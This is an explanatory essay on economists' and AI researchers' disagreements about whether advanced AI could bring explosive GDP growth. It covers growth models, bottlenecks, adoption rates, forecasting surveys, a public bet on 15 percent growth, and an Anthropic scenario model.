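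An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power at all, efficiency would only double.

Ord adds that the speed of the loop depends on its generation time, the time one cycle takes. If every new model takes at least three months to build and test, AI can still improve faster than exponentially, with each model a bigger advance than the last. But it can't approach a singularity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Many models of AI research leave out this middle case because their equations allow only a singularity or two kinds of growth without acceleration.

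Even very rapid progress in AI research might not raise GDP much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve its own algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A computer can check immediately whether a program runs faster, but managing a building site has no such test. AI could therefore become superhuman at optimising software while a lack of data limits it in other work. Growth would explode only if the progress carried over to other work.

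### Growth has accelerated before

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer studied a million years of population history and found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. He attributed this to a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better ideas made it possible to feed more people. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of Davidson's report, the acceleration lasted until about 1900, when population stopped responding to higher output in this way. AI could restart the acceleration, because a richer economy could build more AI systems to do research even if people didn't have more children.

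The early data are weak, however, because nobody measured the world's population or output in 10,000 BC. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge doubts about these figures and about whether growth accelerated as gradually as the theory implies. If growth mostly jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, better institutions might explain the jump just as well as a larger population does. That would weaken the case for expecting additional researchers to speed up growth.

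Income per person in Western Europe and the United States grew about thirteen times faster after 1900 than before 1820, and this acceleration is well documented. Going from 2 to 30 percent annual growth would be a similar increase. But the earlier acceleration took most of a century, and people who predict explosive growth in the 2030s expect this one to take about a decade.

### How much has to be automated

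In Korinek and Suh's 18 percent scenario, machines eventually become able to do all human work, but growth can take off slightly before that point. If automation advances faster than firms can build machines, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do, and each new machine is as useful as an extra worker. Trammell and Korinek point out that while this shortage lasts, growth follows the same path as under full automation. Wages in the scenario rise at first, then fall and stay low.

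Output can also grow explosively for a while without full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that machines do 90 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts, and that the people and equipment they replace move to the remaining 10 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, output rises 100-fold. If this takes less than about 17 years, growth averages more than 30 percent a year. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output still rises 27-fold, and growth averages 30 percent a year if this takes about 12 years.

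The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity. At the rates Jones and Tonetti found, automation would take 55 to 135 years, so even a 100-fold gain would add only about 3.5 to 9 percentage points to annual growth. Assuming unlimited amounts is also generous, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

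In Epoch AI's simulation, GATE, the economy can grow 20 percent a year well before AI can do most tasks, so rapid growth requires less automation than in the other models. But the default version has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the economy growing by 23 percent in 2027. Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who helped develop the model, consider that growth forecast extremely unlikely.

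They therefore added three frictions. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors think there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. And workers who lose their tasks can't move to other ones. With all three frictions, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, but growth becomes explosive only around full automation. The model's prediction of double-digit growth is therefore fairly robust, unlike its prediction of explosive growth from partial automation.

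Even the 12 percent figure deserves some caution, because with the first two frictions, simulated investment in AI in 2025 is still about 15 percent of world output. That is far more than actual investment, and Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why. GATE also leaves out the slow spread of technology and the need for robots to do physical tasks. Other omissions make its forecasts too low, since the model has no TFP growth and doesn't allow AI software to improve explosively on a fixed number of chips.

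*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for RAND by Sytsma (2025), compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can replace people and copy themselves. Between 2025 and 2045, annual growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the world with agents, with a median difference of 2.6. The difference reaches 25 points or more by 2045 in economies where agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. Smaller shares bring much smaller gains, so replacing most researchers may not be enough for explosive growth if people remain essential to the rest of the work.

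### The odds

The people who developed these arguments are less certain of explosive growth than the models might imply. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that Davidson put the chance of human-level AI arriving in time for explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30 percent. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he put the chance of explosive growth at about 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a one in ten chance of explosive growth this century.

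Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are about even. They consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, physical limits, slow automation, the difficulty of aligning AI with human goals, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. They find none decisive but think several could matter, especially in combination.

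Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards for evading it would be so large. Their main historical example is Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out of the country from the 1780s onwards, and by the 1840s the government had given up. But data centres are harder to hide than spinning machines, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that governments could restrict large training runs for some time. They expect this to become more difficult as better software and cheaper chips reduce the computing power and money that advanced AI requires.

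Even odds of explosive growth by 2100 is a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's or Douglas's predictions for the next decade. Someone could accept those odds and still expect growth of about 3 percent throughout the 2030s.

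## Why very capable AI may still bring single-digit growth

Benjamin Moll, a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago, accept that AI may become extremely capable. But they don't expect it to make the economy grow by 10 percent a year or more in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. That is still faster than the 3.5 percent that the typical economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expects in the late 2040s, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030.

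According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending money on the things AI has automated.
- The extra output finds buyers, and investment keeps up.
- No cyber incident does ruinous damage.
- AI automates research.

If each of these had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. But they probably aren't independent, since an AI system that can run a research project can presumably also do most office work. The chance of all five would therefore be higher. It's also debatable whether 10 percent growth needs all five.

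### Electric motors and computers

Fast automation of the whole economy would break with history. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machines in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

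In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft that drove the machines through belts. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so owners crowded the machines onto several floors near the engine. Many of the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then put all the machines on one floor, arrange them in the order of the work, and switch off any that weren't in use. But this usually required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to abandon it. Productivity growth in American manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. David linked roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors.

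The productivity boom that economists credit to computers also came late. It began only in the mid-1990s, although Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. Gwern Branwen, in the *‘tech economics’ directory* on his website, attributes such delays to inertia. Existing companies are organized around people, so managers have to rethink the whole company before machines can do much for it.

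In 2022, the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian predicted that American economic growth would rise to more than 20 percent within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) replied that electricity and consumer goods had created an entirely different world in the 50 years after 1870, apparently without growth rates that high.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time and distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the work and training their colleagues. The firm now makes 90 units with the same number of employees, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten are creating a better way of running the firm, which is valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output.

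A few years later, the new methods allow 100 employees to make 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the earlier investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. They estimated that if official statistics had counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software, American TFP would have been about 16 percent higher in 2017.

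The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because economists would expect them both early in a boom and if AI were useless to most firms. To tell the two apart, they need to know whether firms are spending a lot on reorganisation. The J-curve also doesn't imply that growth will stay low, since the later rise in measured productivity is steeper than it would be if statisticians had counted everything.

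### Why AI could spread faster

Reorganising companies around AI should cost less than reorganising them around earlier technologies did. Electricity needed power stations, cables and new factories, while AI reaches offices over existing networks, so a company can give thousands of employees access to a new model in a day. AI can also help with its own installation, by writing the software that connects it to a company's records or by turning employees' explanations of their work into written procedures.

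In his 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk, Besiroglu argued that past automation replaced small parts of production, and each replacement required expensive changes to everything around it. An AI system that can do whatever a person can would need fewer such changes, much as a firm doesn't have to rebuild its office for a new remote employee.

New firms could also replace slow ones. A start-up that has 1 percent of a market and doubles its share every year has 64 percent after six years. Branwen's account of inertia also allows for sudden change, because a crisis can push companies to adopt technologies they have long neglected. But few firms manage six doublings in a row, and in industries such as health care and construction, new firms would need licences, sites and customers' trust. Fast-growing industries with new factories were among the first to give each machine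 its own motor, but the change still took decades.

Imas himself expects that some effects could be abrupt. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) summarises his work with co-authors, which distinguishes AI that is good at single tasks from AI agents that can coordinate work within a firm. Better performance on single tasks would change wages and prices gradually and leave most industries structured much as they are now. Once agents could coordinate well enough, employment, wages and market concentration could change suddenly. The pace of automation may therefore depend more on whether groups of agents can run a business than on how well AI writes or codes.

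### "A billion little bottlenecks"

In an early direct exchange between the two sides, Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether growth would be at least ten times its usual rate for a decade or more if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent, while Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, put it at 10 to 20 percent.

Clancy began with a simple model of invention, in which every new technology requires many tasks and inventors can't skip any of them. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets about 1 percent more workers. But invention also gets harder, so each task needs 1 percent more work than the year before. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2 percent. Growth becomes explosive only if automation gets much faster or reaches every task.

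Besiroglu thought partial automation could achieve much more than this, because companies can easily multiply digital workers. If machines did 75 percent of all tasks, he estimated, a roughly tenfold increase in digital workers would have the same effect as doubling the human workforce. Clancy answered that firms could also have built as many cranes and industrial robots as they liked, yet growth remained steady. Besiroglu argued that AI is different because engineers had to design each of those machines for its job, whereas extra computing power makes an AI model better at many jobs at once.

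Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. If an AI system can learn a job only by doing it, it may learn no faster than a human apprentice. Crops take time to grow and diseases to progress. Drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission, and lawyers, engineers and plumbers need licences. Some work is also a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If two rival companies both use AI to improve their advertising, they may end up where they started.

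Liability could slow the adoption of AI even where the law permits its use. When an engineer approves a bridge, someone is responsible if it falls down. A company that leaves the decision to AI has to bear that risk itself or find an insurer, who can't easily set a price without years of claims data.

On regulation, Besiroglu replied that the cost of training an AI model falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and governments would need extraordinary surveillance to prevent it. This is a good argument against relying on a training ban, but a much weaker one against licensing rules, because a hospital that replaces its doctors with unapproved software is easy to find. Besiroglu also expects the potential profits to create strong pressure to change such rules.

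He was more confident that AI could save time in research. A company could launch dozens of different rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, watching it explode and redesigning it. That would be wasteful, but a much richer economy could afford it. AI could also plan more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. It's less clear how much these methods would speed up a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

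Besiroglu argued that a shortage of a raw material can seriously limit growth only if the material is vital, nothing can replace it, and even a huge effort couldn't increase the supply about tenfold. Energy meets the first two conditions, so whether it limits growth depends on how quickly countries can produce more of it. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that a century of growth at 3.5 percent a year would make the world economy about 30 times larger, and that there aren't enough of the resources people use today to support that. At 30 percent a year, the same expansion would take 13 years, but in the United States a single long-distance power line can take ten years to approve and build.

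GDP can grow without a matching increase in energy use. American electricity consumption was almost the same in 2020 as in 2005, even though the economy grew by more than a quarter. But an economy full of data centres and robots would probably need far more power.

Clancy conceded that no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth. He expects different bottlenecks to hold back different industries, while the products of industries without any become so cheap that they hardly count in GDP. He also considered many of Besiroglu's answers speculative. By the end, Besiroglu thought the chance of explosive growth, given sufficiently advanced AI, was between 25 and 75 percent. Clancy proposed that they meet again when GDP per person has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

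### What people would buy

Even if automation is fast, the Baumol effect can hold back GDP growth, because statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. Suppose the output of automated products grows by 30 percent a year and the output of everything else by 1 percent. GDP grows by 9.7 percent if automated products account for 30 percent of spending, but by only 3.9 percent if their share falls to 10 percent as they get cheaper.

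Imas expects such a shift in spending for a psychological reason. Fortune (2026) reports that he and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay about twice as much for the same product after learning that a randomly chosen group wouldn't be allowed to buy it. In a later study with Graelin Mandel, this premium was much smaller when AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that AI could easily make more. Imas therefore expects spending and jobs to move towards what he calls the "relational sector", where customers pay partly for a human's involvement.

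The experiments show that people value exclusivity, which isn't quite the same as valuing human service. Someone who pays extra for a signed print may still prefer a cheap robotaxi to a human driver. Growth also depends on the size of the relational sector. According to notes on a talk published by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, relational work will keep a double-digit share of all work. If that meant 20 percent of the economy, and AI made the other 80 percent unlimited within 15 years, output would still rise fivefold with an elasticity of substitution of one half, or more than 11 percent a year.

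A preference for human contact therefore does not rule out double-digit growth, unless people want much more of it than that or the elasticity is lower. According to the same notes, however, most careers are in a "messy middle", where the thinking is bundled with social and physical tasks. AI would assist people in these careers without replacing them, so much less than 80 percent of the economy would become unlimited.

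### Buyers and investment

If AI replaces many workers, more income will go to the owners of machines and less to people who spend most of what they earn. Companies may then hesitate to expand because they can't be sure who will buy their products. In *Alex Imas*, an interview on the Substack *Empiricrafting*, Imas discusses such a collapse in demand and whether AI could make growth negative.

Growth depends greatly on how much of the money the owners save. In a model of automation by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, annual growth is either 11.7 or 2.2 percent, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). In both his model and the simpler formula for an economy that runs entirely on machines, saving pays for new machines. Suppose a machine takes two years to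 produce as much as it cost, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The formula then gives growth of 10 percent if people save 30 percent of their income, and 2.5 percent if they save 15 percent.

Even if wages fall, there may still be enough buyers. A company that buys robots to build more robots is a customer too, so output could in principle grow quickly while most households became poorer. Governments could also tax the owners of machines and give the money to people who would spend it. But investors would have to keep financing new machines for years, through recessions and political backlash. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, households that live from one pay cheque to the next suffer substantial losses.

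### Cyber incidents

A cyberattack would have to be extremely destructive for its direct damage alone to prevent double-digit growth. If one stopped all production in the United States for a week, the country would lose about 2 percent of a year's output. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 12 percent would still grow by about 10 percent.

The reaction to a cyberattack could cost the economy more than the attack itself. Fast automation requires companies to give AI agents access to payments, factories and power grids, and a disaster might persuade companies or governments to withdraw that access. Better models don't necessarily make companies less safe, because AI can also find and repair security flaws. But the repairs have to reach old equipment that nobody has updated for years, which may be where an attack would do the most damage.

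### Automated research

The condition that AI must automate research is the most doubtful of the five. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work than by automating research, because deliberate research contributes less to growth than people assume and research jobs are unusually hard to automate. Machines that build more machines can bring rapid growth without any new technology, so double-digit growth might begin before AI can do research by itself.

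If automation is more limited, growth depends heavily on research. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. The number of automated researchers could grow much faster than that, but they would still need laboratories.

Benjamin Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all research tasks that don't require physical activity, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, according to EconoTimes. Suppose that research throughout the economy became four times as productive and TFP growth rose in proportion, from about 1.2 percent a year to nearly 5. Once firms had invested in the machines to match, output per hour would grow by about 7 percent a year, which is far above historical rates but still below 10 percent.

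Computing power limits the pace of AI research itself. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the Gemini programme would be about five times faster with ten times as much computing power. On that estimate, doubling the computing power would make it about 60 percent faster. But the magazine expects AI companies to use most new chips to serve their customers.

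### A bet on 15 percent growth

Moll bet on his view in August 2026, staking $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. Imas isn't a party to the bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which also cover two bets by Andrew Ho. He staked $100,000 against $25,000 from Samuel Albanie, and another $100,000 against $25,000 from Tom Cohen.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The bettors agreed to count only humans as "persons", even if official statistics some day include AI systems in the population. The bet pays out as soon as growth passes the threshold. If Moll loses, his $40,000 goes to a charity that MacAskill chooses.

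MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the general argument for expecting such rapid change. They think AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, with an explosion in intelligence leading to explosions in technology and industry. But MacAskill doesn't have to consider 15 percent growth likely to take the bet, because at these odds it is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 20 percent. Moll's side is worth taking for anyone who puts it below. Their estimates of that chance could be far apart or fairly close, such as 15 and 25 percent.

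Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. The economist Gad Levanon in effect does too. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that he expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

The economist Bryan Caplan has changed his mind about AI but not about growth. He had bet Matthew Barnett that AI wouldn't soon get top grades on his economics exams. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he admits that he will probably lose, and offers to bet against Barnett's growth forecast as well. Barnett already had such a bet with Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption rises to more than 130 percent of its previous peak in a single year before 2043.

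### How many firms use AI, and for how much work

Around the beginning of 2026, about 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI in at least one part of their business. These firms employ a considerably larger share of workers, because large companies are more likely to use AI. But the survey counts a firm as a user whether AI agents run its whole customer service department or one employee drafts emails with a chatbot.

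Surveys of workers give a better idea of how much work involves AI. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that by August 2025 more than half of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, but that workers used it during only 5.7 percent of their working hours. They estimated that it saved 1.6 percent of all working hours. These figures are probably too low for late 2026, because AI agents have improved greatly since then and can work for hours without supervision. Surveys of this kind don't count those unsupervised hours, so they will become less informative as automation advances.

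Still, the time savings started from a low level. Even if workers had used all the time they saved to produce more, the economy would have had a one-time gain of only about 1.6 percent. To raise annual growth from 2 to 10 percent through time savings alone, AI would have to save about another 7 percent of all working hours every year.

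## Whether they disagree about AI, about economics or about how to reason

The economist Tom Cunningham, whose table of forecasts runs from 0.07 to 30 points a year, attributes the range mainly to disagreement about how fast AI will improve. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote in 2025, as quoted by Karger and colleagues. He thinks forecasters differ less about AI's current effect on the economy, how quickly it will spread, and how well its work can replace human work. If he is right, an economist who became convinced that AI would soon do most jobs would also forecast very fast growth.

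The published forecasts give him some support. Cunningham lists the assumptions behind each one, and the highest assume much better AI. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, for example, depends on machines learning to do every task. In their business-as-usual scenario, some tasks are always too complex for machines, and output doesn't take off.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two lower forecasts, by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel, who reach very different results with the same formula. They differ mainly in what they assume AI can do and how cheap it will get. But the formula is only meant for small changes. Once AI can do most work, economists also have to decide how much the tasks it can't do will limit the gains from those it can, and they have no agreed formula for that.

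### Testing the claim

Karger and colleagues could test Cunningham's claim because their survey respondents estimated the probability of each AI scenario and forecast growth within it. If economists disagreed only about AI, they would assign very different probabilities to rapid progress but expect similar growth if it happened.

The researchers explain their method with two imaginary forecasters:

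| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth if it isn't | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A's overall forecast is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2, or 4.4 percent. Both forecasters think growth could easily be about a percentage point higher or lower than they expect if progress is rapid, and a little over half a point higher or lower if it isn't.

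Now put all the growth rates that A and B consider possible into one distribution. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out they are. Some of the spread comes from disagreement between A and B, and some from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The table divides up the variance in the example and in the actual survey, in percent:

| Source of variance | Example | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
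|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3 | 16.1 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 31.1 |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 78 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8 | 78.7 | 75.3 | 79.7 | 65.1 |

A and B disagree mostly about AI, as Cunningham would expect, but the economists disagree mostly about what AI would do to growth. For 2030, that disagreement accounts for 16.1 percent of the variance, about fifty times as much as disagreement about which scenario will happen. The AI experts show the same pattern. Most of the variance exists because people are very unsure of their own forecasts, not because they disagree with each other.

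A simpler check gives a similar result. Economists who gave rapid progress a higher probability than the median economist did expected only slightly faster growth, and their forecasts overlapped heavily with everyone else's. Disagreement about AI also doesn't explain why economists and AI experts differ, since the two groups gave rapid progress almost the same probability. Their forecasts diverge mainly when both assume rapid progress.

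### Why disagreement about AI counts for so little

The 0.3 percent is easy to misread. In this method,

variance from disagreement about AI = variance of the probabilities × (growth if rapid − growth if not)²

Even a large disagreement about AI progress adds little to disagreement about growth if people think AI makes little difference to growth. The published figures imply that the economists' probabilities of rapid progress typically differ from their average by about 8 percentage points, and that they expect growth to be only about one point higher if progress is rapid. If they expected it to be seven points higher and nothing else changed, disagreement about AI progress would contribute as much variance to their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects.

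The share is tiny because most of these economists believe that even very capable AI would raise growth only a little by 2030. If someone thinks such AI would add 15 points to growth, their forecast depends almost entirely on whether they expect it to arrive. Cunningham's claim may therefore hold for people who take explosive growth seriously but not for the typical economist.

The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario combines research, programming, writing and robotics and has no upper limit, so one economist might imagine AI that is slightly better than people while another imagines AI that is far better. According to their written reasons, respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. This could matter a great deal because growth models give very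 different results depending on whether machines can do physical work. Karger and colleagues think differences in interpretation account for only a small part of the result, because most respondents seem to have read the scenarios similarly.

The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. Economists disagreed widely about the chance of slow progress but expected growth to be only about 0.6 points lower with slow than with moderate progress. Separating the two would probably move just one or two of the 16 points from economics to AI.

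A bigger problem is that the test poorly represents people with the most extreme views. Someone who expects AI to be designing its own successors by 2028 had to choose the same scenario as someone who expects it to be a bit better than a good professional by 2030, and few people with extreme views may have taken part. The test is good evidence about ordinary economists and AI specialists, but much weaker evidence about why Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner disagree.

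### One model, three growth rates

Korinek has modelled very fast growth, while Jones has mostly stressed weak links, yet they built a model together, with three co-authors, for the Anthropic Institute. If they can agree on one set of equations, economics may not be what divides the two sides.

Korinek and colleagues use a task-based model in which AI affects only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. These make up 62 percent of American employment. The researchers estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of all work and that people were using it for about a tenth of that. Their three scenarios make different assumptions about 2030:

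| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP compared with no AI** | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
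| **GDP growth** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Unemployment** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows account for most of the difference in GDP. Compared with the modest scenario, AI in the extreme scenario can affect 2.5 times as much work, people use it for three times the share of that work, and the gain on each task is 2.7 times as large on the model's logarithmic scale. These factors multiply to about twenty, which is also roughly the ratio between the GDP gains in the two scenarios.

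Two of these three settings describe AI itself, which supports Cunningham's view. The third, adoption, matters just as much. If AI were as good as in the extreme scenario but people used it as little as in the modest one, the same multiplication suggests that GDP would be only about 11 percent higher by 2030.

The growth rate of 15.4 percent is for the single year before January 2030. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, so the scenarios hardly differ before 2028. In the extreme scenario, growth averages about 10 percent a year from mid-2026. The simulation ends in January 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics, so it doesn't predict whether growth would stay at 15 percent. AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because researchers still have physical tasks to do, so faster research isn't the reason for the high growth rate.

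Some purely economic assumptions matter less. AI needs data centres and other equipment, and the model has a number for how readily investors supply more capital when its price rises. With the standard value of 3, a 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital brings in 3 percent more of it. Korinek and colleagues also tried other values for the extreme scenario:

| Ease of adding capital | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI |
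|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% higher | 9% lower |
| 3 | 32% higher | 10% higher |
| 6 | 37% higher | 18% higher |
| Unlimited | 43% higher | 30% higher |

Lowering the number from 6 to 3 cuts the gain in GDP by about five points, and lowering it from 3 to 1 cuts it by another eleven. The gain at 6 is still only double the gain at 1, compared with a twentyfold difference between scenarios. Capital affects wages much more than it affects GDP, because its owners collect more of the gains when it is scarce.

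Even with the standard value, workers as a group gain almost nothing in the extreme scenario, because their share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, which cancels out the growth in GDP. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Other workers earn about a third more.

This is only limited evidence that economists agree about the economics. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in every scenario and don't report results for any other value. Jones and Tonetti had used 0.3, and in their own model that choice could determine whether growth explodes. The Anthropic model also leaves out robots and most of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce explosive growth through research. The researchers say they probably underestimate the effect of innovation. Korinek and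 Jones may have found it easier to agree because the model leaves out much of what economists dispute, and they give no probabilities for the scenarios.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports disagreements among the economists who reviewed an early draft. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

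The economist Diane Coyle criticises this whole line of research in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She writes that economists almost always ask how much more AI will let people produce and rarely ask what the extra output will be for. The Anthropic model is open to this objection because it leaves out the possibility that unemployment reduces spending and so puts even more people out of work. Coyle also points out that growth in the extreme scenario would be comparable to China's during the quarter century when it went from a poor agricultural country to a high-technology economy.

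Anthropic, which published the model, sells AI and benefits if people believe AI will transform the economy. The researchers also used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to help with the research and writing, and they used data on how people use Claude to estimate how much work AI can affect. But a scenario with 12 percent unemployment is not an obvious way to promote AI, and anyone can change the main settings on Anthropic's website and see how the results change. The equations are therefore easier to trust than the choice of scenarios. Readers may assume that the middle of the three scenarios is the most likely, although Korinek and colleagues don't claim that.

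### Two ways to arrive at a forecast

For the same project, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new job. They then put each person's answers into the model instead of asking for a growth forecast.

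The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in the year before 2030, which works out to an average of roughly 3.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly to forecast growth for those years, the median answer was 2.4 percent, or 3.5 percent assuming rapid AI progress. So people's beliefs about AI, combined with a fairly ordinary economic model, imply much faster growth than people themselves forecast.

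The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys had different respondents and AI improved in the months between them. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions used in the model. The model may also overestimate how much of the time AI saves turns into output. Still, the gap of more than a point suggests people get different answers when they build a forecast from its parts than when they start from past growth.

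Economists in the Karger survey mostly reasoned from history. The researchers used a language model to identify and count the reasons in the written answers, and checked its work by hand. The most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. The economists also expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of AI's benefits, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres to limit its use. Some thought rapid progress could itself reduce growth, if millions of people left the workforce or society became unstable.

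Forecasters call this reasoning from base rates. They start with how often something has happened and adjust for what is different this time. This protects them from giving too much weight to a good story, and it has worked for American growth for 150 years. But a base rate depends on which past cases count as similar, and AI resembles electricity in some ways and a large increase in the number of workers in others. Most of the economists' reasons would also apply to almost any new technology. Karger and colleagues conclude that the answers depended more on general views about economies and institutions than on how capable AI was in each scenario.

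Many AI researchers extrapolate too, but from the abilities of AI systems. If AI can now complete software tasks that take a person a day, and that length kept doubling every four months, then in two years it could complete tasks that take a person about three months. People who took such trends seriously have often been right about what AI would be able to do. But the calculation doesn't include the cost of the work, how much anyone would pay for it, or how long an organisation such as a hospital would take to reorganise around AI.

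The two extrapolations are compatible. Computers improved enormously for decades while the economy grew at about 2 percent a year. Anyone who predicts explosive growth has to explain why the next improvements in AI will affect GDP so much more than past improvements in computing did. The usual answer is that AI will replace whole workers instead of single tasks, but neither trend line shows whether it will.

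### What each side thinks the other overlooks

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks economics training makes it harder to reason well about future AI. In a 2025 essay, *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, he considers AI that can do whatever an ambitious adult can, such as found a company or learn a new trade. Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital, and they tend to think of this AI as capital because it would run on chips. Capital sits idle until somebody finds a use for it, but the AI Byrnes describes could find its own work, as a skilled and enterprising immigrant does, without waiting for companies to work out how to use it.

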